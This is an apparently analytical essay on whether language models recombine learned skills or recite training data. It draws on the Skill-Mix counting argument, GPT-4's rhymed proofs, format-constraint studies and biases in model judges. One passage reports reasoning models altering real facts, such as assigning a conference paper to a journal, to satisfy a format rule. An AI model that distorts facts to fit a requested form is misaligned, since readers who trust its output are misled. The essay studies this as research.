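GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, and some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy in arithmetic. The errors also seem to depend on familiarity. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. In one drawing test, GPT-4 was asked to draw a house upside down. It seems to have understood the instruction, because it put a marker line where an upside-down picture needs it, but it drew the house the right way up.

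But the models mostly stayed above chance on the altered tasks, and GPT-4 did better on the altered versions of problems that were also easier for it under the normal rules. Recitation alone would explain neither result. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

Recombining learned pieces is how anyone generalizes to new combinations, which weakens the word "only" in the claim that mashups show only surface recombination. If a model that has learned to carry digits is told to carry at nine and gets the right answer, that counts as compositional generalization. The disagreement is therefore about the size and kind of the pieces. A model that joins steps such as "carry when the column reaches the base" can handle many more new tasks than one that joins whole stock phrases, which will fail as soon as a task needs a phrase that nobody has written.

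Later models still fall for altered questions, though less often in some tests. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different correct answers. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the stock solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports the same weakness on "unpuzzles", famous puzzles changed to make them trivial. An unpuzzle might ask how a farmer can cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds both.

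In 2026, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, gave models tables of football data and asked 214 questions about them. They then swapped facts in the tables, such as countries' capitals and clubs' stadiums, and asked matching questions again. A model that reads the tables should do equally well both times. The results for two small commercial models, in percent correct, were:

| Type of question | GPT-5.4-Mini, real facts | GPT-5.4-Mini, altered facts | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, real facts | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, altered facts |
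| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up one fact | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Follow links between tables | 94.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 | 88.6 |
| Compare, count or order by date | 77.0 | 58.1 | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| All questions | 90.2 | 79.9 | 95.8 | 92.1 |

Both models easily copied a false capital from a table, but they fell back on familiar facts when the question took several steps. Wang and Liu often found the model appealing to real-world facts in its explanations. For Gemini, the gap is only eight questions out of 214. The researchers also did not ask the models to reason step by step, which might have helped.

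*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports low scores on WhatIfBench, a test of 220 open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 52.0. I doubt these scores are much evidence of recitation, because the same six models scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, an older test whose questions also start from a false premise but have short answers. WhatIfBench also has no matching questions about the real world and no human scores for comparison, and its graders are told to choose the lower score when in doubt.

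Among the weak answers from GPT-5.5, the strongest model, 14.5% drifted from the premise back into the familiar world, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models. Missing or unsupported causal steps were much more common than drift for every model, and affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers. So the models mainly struggled to explain a long chain of consequences properly.

### The same mistakes in people

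These failures don't show that models match patterns instead of reasoning, because people can reason and they fail in similar ways. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday situations with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and often went wrong when it was on the table. People were also better at working out compass directions from Chicago than from a painting, though the geometry is the same.

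People got 71% right overall, and GPT-5.2 got 87%. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so the errors were not just carelessness. Studdiford and Lupyan then changed the activity of different neurons in the models. The neurons that responded to a question's particular content did more to make a model's answers humanlike than those that responded to its abstract structure. They argue that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday things.

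The likeness is limited, since the model that best matched people's answers was a small one that got only 61% right, and the most accurate models resembled people less. Wu and colleagues would also object that people can usually work out an unfamiliar version of a task given enough time, even if they stumble at first. Most people would get base-nine addition right with a pencil and half an hour. That standard is reasonable, but it has to apply to models too, and o1, which had time to work, formed acronyms from second letters almost perfectly.

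## Whether the combination was new to the model

The argument for flexible combination assumes that the training data did not contain the combination. For the rhyming proof, this is doubtful. Mishra's *The infinity of primes (proof as poem)* put Euclid's proof into rhyming verse on a public blog in January 2010, twelve years before GPT-4 wrote its couplets, and it follows the same argument as GPT-4's poem.

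Mishra drafted the poem from memory, then looked for published proofs to link to and found that the draft contained "subtle but critical mistakes". One of the web pages Mishra found also had the proof wrong. After repairing the poem, Mishra thought it was sound and that writing it had been a good way to learn the proof. Mishra had already explained other theorems in rhyme, and several other bloggers were writing mathematics and science poems at the time.

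A broad sample of the web may well include a rhymed proof of this theorem. Only OpenAI could check whether GPT-4's training data did, because the company has not published it. Mishra's earlier poem doesn't show that GPT-4 copied anything. GPT-4 multiplies the primes and adds one in a single couplet, while Mishra takes ten lines. Both poems rhyme on "contradiction", which Mishra pairs with "fiction" and GPT-4 with "eviction", but a poet can hardly avoid the word in this kind of proof, and English has few rhymes for it.

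The precedent also shows that whether a text is new depends on how specifically it is described. A rhymed proof that there are infinitely many primes was not new in 2022, but a sixteen-line one in which the finite list "needs eviction" probably was. Almost any text is new if described in enough detail. One way to avoid this problem is to fix a list of parts in advance, draw combinations at random, and estimate how many of them the training data could contain.

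### Random draws in Skill-Mix

For Skill-Mix, the test that produced GPT-4's boastful duelist, Yu and colleagues chose 101 language skills from Wikipedia and from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think and feel). Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it probably appears on its own in any large model's training data. The team also chose 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire, whose names make up about one in a million words of ordinary text. For each task, a program picks k skills and one topic at random. When k is 5, there are nearly eight billion possible tasks.

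Skill-Mix excludes skills that a model might show by accident and skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony. The paper lists only ten of its skills and ten of its topics, to stop developers from training on the full list.

The prompt defines each of the k skills, gives an example, and asks for a short text on the topic that shows them all. The text may have at most k − 1 sentences, which usually forces at least one sentence to show two skills. The model then gets a chance to improve its answer. A text can earn k + 3 points: one for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length.

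Another model, either GPT-4 or Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, grades the answers. In one example with k = 3, the topic was sewing and the skills were metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). The answer began "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies" and ended by asking whether birdsong sounds like Mozart. The grader accepted the metaphor and the red herring but gave no credit for modus ponens. The text has an "if" and a "then", but it never asserts the "if" part.

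The student model writes three texts for each task. The grader marks each text three times and takes a majority vote on every point, and only the best text counts. Yu and colleagues ran 100 tasks for each value of k when GPT-4 was the grader. They also tried the test themselves with k = 4 and needed over seven minutes per answer.

They made the test harsher in two ways. First, a skill earns no point if the text mentions its name, as when GPT-4 had a duelist "clutch the second sword like a red herring in a debate". The strictest version also drops the 17 most common skills. These are GPT-4's rates of full marks, as graded by GPT-4:

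| Skills (k) | Standard version | No point if the skill is named | Common skills also removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | .94 | .91 | .95 |
| 3 | .68 | .63 | .66 |
| 4 | .52 | .45 | .48 |
| 5 | .36 | .24 | .12 |
| 6 | .29 | .19 | .08 |

No other model got above .09 at k = 4, even in the standard version. GPT-3.5 scored .53 at k = 2 and .08 at k = 4. But the best-of-three rule makes GPT-4 look more dependable than it was. If its three tries were independent, a score of .12 means a single try succeeded about 4% of the time.

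### The counting argument

Yu and colleagues define going beyond a stochastic parrot as correctly using combinations of skills and topic that were not in the training data. They can't search GPT-4's training data, so they estimate how often a random combination would turn up in RedPajama, an open collection of text with 1.2 trillion tokens. They had GPT-4 read thousands of random three-sentence samples from it and judge whether each one showed a given skill or topic. This gave upper limits on two averages. After they removed the 17 common skills, a skill appears in at most 1.44% of samples (p_s), and a topic in at most 0.22% (p_t). The collection has at most 50 billion sentences (L), and each could be the start of a matching text. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of appearances of one combination is

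p_s^k × p_t × L

Take a topic such as beekeeping. About 110 million short texts would be on it (0.0022 times 50 billion). Of these, 1.44% would show the first skill, which leaves 1.6 million, and 1.44% of those would show the second as well. Each further skill divides the number by about 70:

| Skills (k) | Expected appearances of each combination |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 330 |
| 4 | 5 |
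| 5 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.001 |

If combinations of five skills and a topic appear 0.07 times on average, at most 7% of them can appear in the training data. A model that could handle only the combinations it had seen would therefore pass at most 7% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 12% in the strictest version, so some of its successes must have been on new combinations. Yu and colleagues count a model as beyond a parrot only if its score is more than one and a half times the expected number, meaning that over a third of its successes were on new combinations. With five skills, that threshold is about .10, and GPT-4 scored .12. With six, the threshold is about .0015 and GPT-4 scored .08, so nearly all its successes there should be on new combinations.

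When k is small, the argument can't show that a combination was new to the model. A rhyming proof about primes combines roughly two skills with a topic, and at k = 2 the formula predicts 23,000 earlier examples. GPT-4's dueling text combines four skills, and the formula predicts about five earlier examples even if all four are uncommon.

### How much the count can bear

The margin at k = 5 is small enough that sampling error could explain it. Twelve successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 20%. There may also have been far fewer than 100 tasks, because the filter in Yu and colleagues' released code removes every task that contains a common skill. A random set of five skills avoids all 17 common skills only about 39% of the time. The score of .12 would then come from about five successes in 40 tasks, and the true rate could be as low as 5%.

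The estimate also depends on the size of the training data. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) redid it for 2 trillion tokens, the amount LLaMA-2 trained on. The chance that a five-skill combination appears in the training text rises to 11%, and they note that GPT-4 may have trained on more than that. At 11%, GPT-4 no longer meets the original threshold, and at about 2.1 trillion tokens its advantage disappears. The margin is much larger for six skills, where the training data would have to be about 80 times the size of RedPajama before the expected number reached GPT-4's score.

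Errors in the skill frequencies also grow quickly, since the formula multiplies p_s by itself k times. If the true average were 1.61% rather than 1.44%, the expected number at k = 5 would be 0.12, the same as GPT-4's score. The estimate may be too low because the samples had three sentences, while answers may have four at k = 5 and five at k = 6. If a skill's chance of appearing grows in proportion to length, the expected number rises to about 0.29 at k = 5 and 0.02 at k = 6.

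Independence is harder to check. Yu and colleagues tested it for pairs of skills but not for larger groups, which would have taken far too much computation. Independence in pairs is weak evidence of independence in groups of five. Suppose one text in a thousand, such as a good courtroom speech, shows each rhetorical and logical skill five times as often as other texts do. This would raise the frequency of pairs by only 2.4%, which would be very hard to detect. But it would quadruple the frequency of groups of five, to about 0.28 per combination, and multiply the frequency of groups of six by 17, to about 0.016.

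Any one of several plausible problems would defeat the argument at k = 5. At k = 6, no single problem would, but a combination might. Longer samples and a few rich texts would together bring the expected number at k = 6 to about 0.35, well above GPT-4's .08. These corrections are guesses, because nobody knows how far real text departs from the formula. The k = 6 result is decent evidence, though not proof, that GPT-4 handled some unseen combinations in 2023.

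The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction, because skills from distant fields probably appear together less often than the formula implies. That would make more of the combinations new. The real number of rhymed proofs, for example, must be far below the formula's 23,000. But a list of rhetorical and logical skills doesn't span very distant fields. A newspaper columnist might use a metaphor, a loaded question and a statistical syllogism in one paragraph.

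The figures from Zhao and colleagues do not show that a rhetorical skill and a logical one are harder to combine than two skills of the same kind, though the researchers suspected they might be. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B, a small open model, got full marks on 18% of pairs of literary and rhetorical skills and on 48% of pairs from the other categories, such as logic and common sense. It got full marks on 35% of pairs drawn from the whole list, about half of which combine a literary or rhetorical skill with one from another category. If these mixed pairs were much harder, that 35% should have been lower.

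### Graders and stitched text

GPT-4 graded its own texts, and Yu and colleagues found that graders favored their own model family. LLaMA-2 gave the smaller LLaMA-2-7B full marks on 33% of tasks at k = 3 and Mistral-7B on 17%, while GPT-4 gave both of them zero. The bias was smaller in the GPT family. It probably did not create GPT-4's lead, because LLaMA-2 gave GPT-4 .63 at k = 5, far more than GPT-4 gave itself. When Zhao and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to grade small models, it also gave higher scores than GPT-4 did.

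It is less clear whether people would agree with any of the model graders. Yu and colleagues had five researchers grade five of GPT-4's texts. The researchers differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average, so GPT-4 was roughly as good a grader as a single person. But the researchers tended to give lower scores for making sense, a point that the model graders awarded more than 90% of the time. At k = 5, where the argument depends on a difference of about two percentage points, a slightly stricter grader could reverse the result.

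The point graders give for making sense also matters because surface recombination often produces combinations the model hasn't seen, and the count is meant to rule out only a model that repeats combinations it has seen. A program could paste a stock metaphor next to a stock fallacy and change the word "garden" to "beehive". The result would probably be new in Yu and colleagues' sense, and only the graders' opinion that it made sense would separate it from a proper piece of writing. The sewing text moves from its metaphor to its red herring with "but speaking of symphonies", which is close to pasting. So even a flawless count would rule out a lookup table but not a program that stitches stock pieces together.

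Still, the pattern of scores is some evidence against GPT-4 mostly reusing combinations it has seen. If a text gets credit for the share of the skills it shows, GPT-4 scores .85 at k = 4, .79 at k = 5 and .76 at k = 6. A model that depended on having seen the combination should have lost much more, because the average combination goes from about five appearances at k = 4 to almost none at k = 5. GPT-4's rate of full marks does drop from .48 to .12 between those two values, but that strictest measure gives no partial credit.

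### Newer models

Skill-Mix is still in use, though mostly on small models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), for example, tests Llama-3.2-3B on a pair of the ten published skills. Those skills are now a poor test of novelty, because the list and many sample answers have been on the web since 2023. Training data has also grown. The open model OLMo-2 was trained on a collection of 4.2 trillion tokens, and at that size the formula gives 0.24 appearances per combination at k = 5. A model of that generation would need a much higher score than GPT-4's to support the same argument.

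*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Arora's group, is the closest test of recent models. It introduces Skill²-Bench, a benchmark built from 558 skills in nine fields, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task is a chain of two to ten questions within one scenario. Consecutive questions come from different fields, and each question after the first depends on the previous answer. A task might require a mathematical derivation and then a schedule based on the result. In six of the nine fields, answers can be checked against a known solution, which is a big improvement on asking a model whether a text contains a red herring.

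He and colleagues measure how hard it is to switch between two skills with a ratio they call skill entropy. They divide a model's average accuracy on the two skills separately by its accuracy when one skill follows the other, after adding 0.1 to both. A model that gets 70% separately and 50% in sequence has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. A ratio above 1 means the model is less accurate when it has to switch. They calculated the ratios with Claude Opus 4.7 and used them to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard.

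These are accuracies in percent, averaged over coding, logic, mathematics, planning and science:

| Model | One skill at a time | Mixed skills | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 76.3 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 68.2 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9 | 19.9 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 15.8 | −12.6 |

The strongest models lost about five points when they had to mix fields, while the small ones lost a third or more of their score. In Skill-Mix, too, only the largest model could handle many skills. The most common failure was continuing to use the previous step's skill. In one example, a small model finished a geometry question and then answered a creative writing question with a short number. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill for a step roughly halved the accuracy on that step.

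A language model rewrote existing questions to fit each new scenario, so the exact chains are almost certainly new, although the original questions may not be. The results suggest that new chains of distant skills are only slightly harder for the best models than the same skills alone. But a chain is easier than a mashup in one way, because the model can finish the derivation before it starts on the schedule, while each line of a rhyming proof has to work as both correct mathematics and rhyming verse.

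### Rebuilding a text from the web

Researchers could search the training data for evidence instead of relying on estimates. The best-known method measures how much of a finished text could be assembled from pieces already on the web. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) calls its measure the Creativity Index. To compute it, researchers pick a minimum length, such as five words, and find every run of at least that many words that also occurs in a huge reference collection. The text's uniqueness at that length is the share of its words outside all such runs. They then repeat this with longer minimum lengths and add up the uniqueness scores.

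GPT-4's couplet "Multiply them all together, / And add one, just to be clever" has eleven words. If the collection contained "multiply them all together and add one" but no other run of five or more words from the couplet, the remaining four words, or 36%, would be unique at a minimum match length of five, six or seven. From eight words up, nothing would match and the share would be 100%. A couplet with no matches at all would get 100% at every length and so a higher total.

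Checking every possible run of words would take too long, so the search starts at the first word and extends the run until the collection no longer contains it. Then it drops the first word and continues from the same end point, because if the collection contains a run of seven words, it must contain the last six. This takes at most twice as many lookups as there are words in the text. The search can also catch close paraphrases by measuring how far apart the words of two snippets are in meaning.

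Lu and colleagues compared five language models, including ChatGPT, with professional and famous writers, using RedPajama's 900 million web documents as the collection. They gave each model the opening sentence of a human work and asked it to write a passage of a novel, a poem or a speech. They removed documents that copied or quoted the human works, to be fair to the human writers. When they counted only exact matches, the human index was higher than the models' by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

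Counting paraphrases as well raised the human lead in novels from 52% to 103%. Some of the models' phrasing was new only in its wording, since close paraphrases of it were already on the web. This partly supports the surface recombination view, but the method compares phrases, and a shared phrase is weak evidence of a shared idea. An original proof written entirely in stock mathematical phrases might score low, while a rhymed version of Euclid that avoided every phrase in the collection might score high, even though its argument is over two thousand years old.

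Lu and colleagues did not run the same comparison on GPT-4, because much of its training data is private or newer than RedPajama. They compared its writing with text generated by other models instead. A low score against RedPajama would show that GPT-4's poem resembles text on the web, but a high score wouldn't show that the poem was new to GPT-4.

### What exact matching misses

OLMo and OLMo-2 are among the few models whose developers have published the training data, so researchers can compare their output with the text they learned from. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) used these models to test whether new wording is a good sign of creativity. They took 50 passages of fiction from the New Yorker and had the models write passages with similar content. 26 professional writers read the passages closely and judged individual expressions, which counted as creative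 if they made sense alone, fitted the context and seemed original.

The rarer an expression was in the training data, the more likely the writers were to call it creative. But they called only 9% of the rarest quarter creative, compared with 7% of all expressions. The more telling result is that about a quarter of the creative expressions were more familiar than average. One human writer's "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" used ordinary word sequences, and its reader admired it for what it did in the story.

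In the models' passages, but not the human ones, rarer wording was less likely to fit the context. In a small follow-up, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was one of the rarest expressions in the study and did not fit its context. The odds that a reader would find an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human writers. Models can easily produce new word sequences, so a new sequence doesn't show that they combined ideas well.

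Exact matching also can't answer the question about the rhyming proof, even for a model with open training data. A phrase search can look for "multiply them all together", but no phrase is common to all verse proofs. Finding them would require checking whether each document is both a proof and a poem. Yu and colleagues did something like this for their topics, with a sample of just over 8,000 short texts. If a sample of 8,000 contained no rhymed proofs, there could still be up to about 19 million of them among 50 billion texts. Mishra's poem is discussed here only because Mishra remembered writing it.

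## Whether the content stays correct under the form

A poem that nobody has written before can still contain a bad proof. GPT-4's versions of Euclid's argument are short enough to check line by line against its five steps:

1. Suppose a finite list holds every prime.
2. Multiply the listed primes together and add one to get N.
3. No listed prime divides N, because each leaves a remainder of 1.
4. Like every whole number above 1, N has a prime divisor.
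5. That prime is missing from the list, which is a contradiction.

### GPT-4's two proofs, step by step

Mishra gives the text of both proofs that GPT-4 wrote for the Microsoft team. The sixteen-line poem has a four-line introduction, then covers steps 1 and 2 correctly in a couplet each. Step 3 is the weak one because its claim that the new number N "has no prime factors, oh wonder!" comes without a reason. The claim is correct within the supposition, since the list holds every prime and none of them divides N, but the poem never mentions the remainder of 1, which is the reason for adding one. Step 4 has a minor slip, since "every number has a prime" is false for 1, but N is always greater than 1. Step 5 is correct.

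A strict examiner would take off a mark for the missing reason, though many mathematicians would fill it in without noticing. It is hard to tell from the poem why GPT-4 left it out. It may have treated the reason as too obvious to mention, had the reason but failed to fit it into the meter, or only learned that a sentence about prime factors follows the sentence about adding one. The verse did not force the omission, since "Divide it by a prime you knew, / And one is left when you are through" would have fitted, and the introduction had room for it. Asking GPT-4 why the number has no prime factors would have helped to separate these explanations.

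The Shakespearean dialogue assumes that there is a largest prime, P, multiplies all the primes from 2 to P, adds one to get Q, and concludes that Q "must be a prime". This is false as a general claim about numbers. If P is 13, then Q is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The mistake is easy to make because the smaller cases all work. Stopping at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 gives 3, 7, 31, 211 or 2,311, all of which are prime.

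As a step in a proof by contradiction, though, the line is valid. If there were no primes above P, then a number that none of the primes up to P divides would have to be prime itself. The second speaker gives roughly this reason, again without mentioning the remainder. The line doesn't show whether GPT-4 knew that Q need not be prime without that assumption, since a writer who thought Q was always prime would have written the same thing. Asking GPT-4 whether 30,031 is prime would test this.

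The dialogue is also imprecise about how to make Q. It says to "add a one onto the end", which could mean writing the digit 1 after the product, so that 30 becomes 301. The proof happens to work even under this reading, because 301 is ten times 30 plus one and still leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3 or 5. The four lines around this instruction are the only ones in the dialogue that do not form rhyming couplets. The prompt did not ask for rhyme, and one lapse is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if it was hard to rhyme and state the argument precisely at the same time.

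### The same questions with and without a form

To find out whether verse damages proofs, researchers would need many plain proofs and many rhymed ones from the same model. The closest large comparisons test output formats that other software can read instead of verse. The most common is JSON, which puts everything in labeled fields with strict punctuation.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked five models to answer questions in free text, JSON or one of two similar formats. They used nine versions of each prompt so that the result would not depend on a single wording. On grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 got 76% right in free text, 75% when the prompt simply asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields.

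Some of the drops had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% with prescribed JSON fields, but the scoring program couldn't read 60% of its JSON answers to these problems, so bad punctuation probably explains much of the fall. It doesn't explain the drop for GPT-3.5, whose answers were nearly always readable. On another task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field when software forced it to write valid JSON, so it gave its answer before working through the problem. Strict formats sometimes helped on tasks where the model only had to pick a label from a fixed list.

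*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) repeated the comparison with ten newer models, four formats and harder questions, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. In 144 comparisons on the six models with downloadable weights, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in 4. Among the closed models, GPT-5-nano lost about five points on average when the prompt asked for a format, while three newer ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing or gained slightly.

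Software can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. For the open models, Lee and colleagues found that requesting the format lowered scores by about 3.9 points on average, and that blocking tokens lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three models on easier problems, where the request had almost no effect and enforcement lowered scores by 1, 4 and 25 points. The disagreement matters less for poems, because chatbots write rhymes in response to a request, with no software blocking the words that don't rhyme.

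Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, addressed an obvious objection. A prompt that prescribes a format is usually longer and asks for more, and that might do the harm. Fan's JSON prompt asked for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A second prompt asked for the same things in ordinary prose. These are the percentages correct on 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs:

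| Model | Short plain prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points here but none in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan's format required much more text, and Haiku often hit the length limit before it finished. GPT-4o-mini's 28-point loss persisted when the length limit was quadrupled, so the format itself seems to have interfered with its reasoning.

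Fan concludes that a format doesn't reduce a model's accuracy while the model has capacity to spare, but reduces it a lot when the problem is near the limit of what the model can solve. The evidence from the strongest model is thin, because Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition is a difference of seven problems out of 133. The idea also needs a better measure of spare capacity, because Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate with the plain prompt and only Haiku did worse with the format.

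Haiku got 82% right when Fan let it reason in plain language and then convert the solution to JSON, compared with 54% when it did both at once. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy in the same way, and also by letting models think in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Many current models use such a scratchpad by default, whereas GPT-4 in 2022 had to compose its couplets without one.

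A model with a scratchpad can write a proof in prose and then put it into verse, and the second step is ordinary style transfer. A correct rhyming proof from such a model therefore shows that it can prove the theorem and restyle a text, but not that it can do both at once. The combination is still useful, and many human poets would work the same way.

Lee and colleagues asked for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, on 500 open-ended writing tasks, and scores fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100 for five models. Removing the LaTeX code before grading made no real difference, so the prose itself had got worse. Writing freely and reformatting afterwards recovered part of the loss, but hidden thinking before answering did not, and sometimes increased it. If verse works similarly, a scratchpad would do more to keep a proof correct than to keep the poem well written.

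### Short proofs skip steps

JSON barely constrains wording, unlike rhyme and meter, so a study of proof style is closer to the rhyming case. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for full solutions to 382 competition problems, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts that pushed for a particular style. They counted a solution as correct only if the final answer was right and the argument had no gaps.

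Asking for proofs that were easier or harder to follow, or that used more or less calculation, changed the median model's accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.5 points. Requests for brevity lowered it more, by 5.5 points when mild and 10.9 when strong, and one model lost 31.7 points. Petrov and colleagues found that the models skipped critical steps or asserted them without proof.

GPT-4's poem has this fault at step 3. A poem in couplets can be any length, but a short one leaves little room for reasons. Rhymed proofs will probably fail mostly by leaving things out, and these failures will probably become rarer when the prompt allows more lines. However, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, found that asking larger models to be brief raised their accuracy on problems where they do worse than small ones.

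Asking a model to write as a particular character has mixed effects too. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that telling a model it is an expert usually helped or made no difference, but that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, often lowered accuracy even in the largest models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of an expert persona lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Longer personas improved writing and role-play but made coding and mathematics worse. Changing a model's tone through training can also reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the warmer models made more mistakes, particularly when the user had stated a belief about the answer.

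The worst case for a mashup is a form that the true content cannot fit. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested this by asking for computer science references that had to be journal articles, although the field publishes mostly at conferences. Models without a reasoning stage tended to name real papers and break the rule. Reasoning models broke the rule less often, but in 11% to 13% of cases they altered the facts to comply, for example by listing a real conference paper under a journal that never published it. They also invented more references outright. A rhyme scheme puts similar but weaker pressure on the facts in a poem, and the study suggests that extra reasoning can make a model better at changing facts to fit a form.

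### Why judges are a weak point

Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge whether a rhymed proof is correct. This is difficult because the judge sees the verse and the argument together. Skill-Mix's graders favored texts from their own model family, and several newer studies have measured how much a text's style affects the grade for its content.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and bold type. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o scored 0.10. Answer order, a much-discussed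 source of bias, had an effect of at most 0.04.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five models. The sample is small, but the gap is large.

Confident wording has a similar effect on reviews of scientific papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more hesitant version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, without changing the research. For example, a task that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the hesitant one. Six models then reviewed the versions separately.

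All six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hesitant one, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most susceptible, would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant one. Versions that differed in how native the English sounded got nearly the same scores, so the reviewers did not react to every change of style.

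The hesitant versions were rather extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the original papers. A claim hedged that heavily is arguably a weaker claim, and an automatic check of factual consistency also rated the hesitant versions lowest. The effect of tone alone may therefore be smaller than the headline figures. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about rhymed proofs, which tend to sound confident. In the Shakespearean dialogue, the second speaker accepts that Q is prime by saying "it's crystal clear", and a reader who likes the tone may not ask why Q is prime.

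Rewriting can also be part of the remedy. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, graded solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe how they first had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every proof in one plain, formal style. The instructions told it to keep each claim, each computation and each mistake, and the researchers checked that it did. Three model judges then graded the restyled proofs, and people reviewed all the grades. These are the scores in percent:

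| Proofs written by | After human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 | 47.0 |

Even with most differences in style removed, two of the three judges graded the weaker proofs much too generously. Style is therefore only part of the problem, since judges also miss mathematical errors. GPT-5.4 matched the human grades almost exactly, but the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations and may have relied on them.

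Model judges do not seem to show all the same biases on proofs as on prose. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model judges with human experts on university-level proofs. After controlling for proof quality, it found almost no favoritism by judges toward their own model family. Differences in leniency between areas of mathematics were much larger.

### Scoring the form and the content separately

A single overall score for a rhymed proof doesn't show whether the rhyme or the proof succeeded. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in a simpler task, putting a short answer inside a box. One model usually wrote the answer without the box, so a strict scoring program could not read it. Another drew the box but put no answer in it in 20% of its replies under one condition. The program would give both kinds of reply zero, though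 only the second failed on content.

Evaluators should check that the content is correct before they judge its style, as the proof-style study shows. Petrov and colleagues compared the style of two proofs only when both were correct. When they dropped this rule, the five most accurate models did worse on 18 of 20 style ratings, because weaker models' wrong proofs were often short and simple. A contest for the most graceful rhymed proof would have the same flaw if nobody checked the mathematics first.

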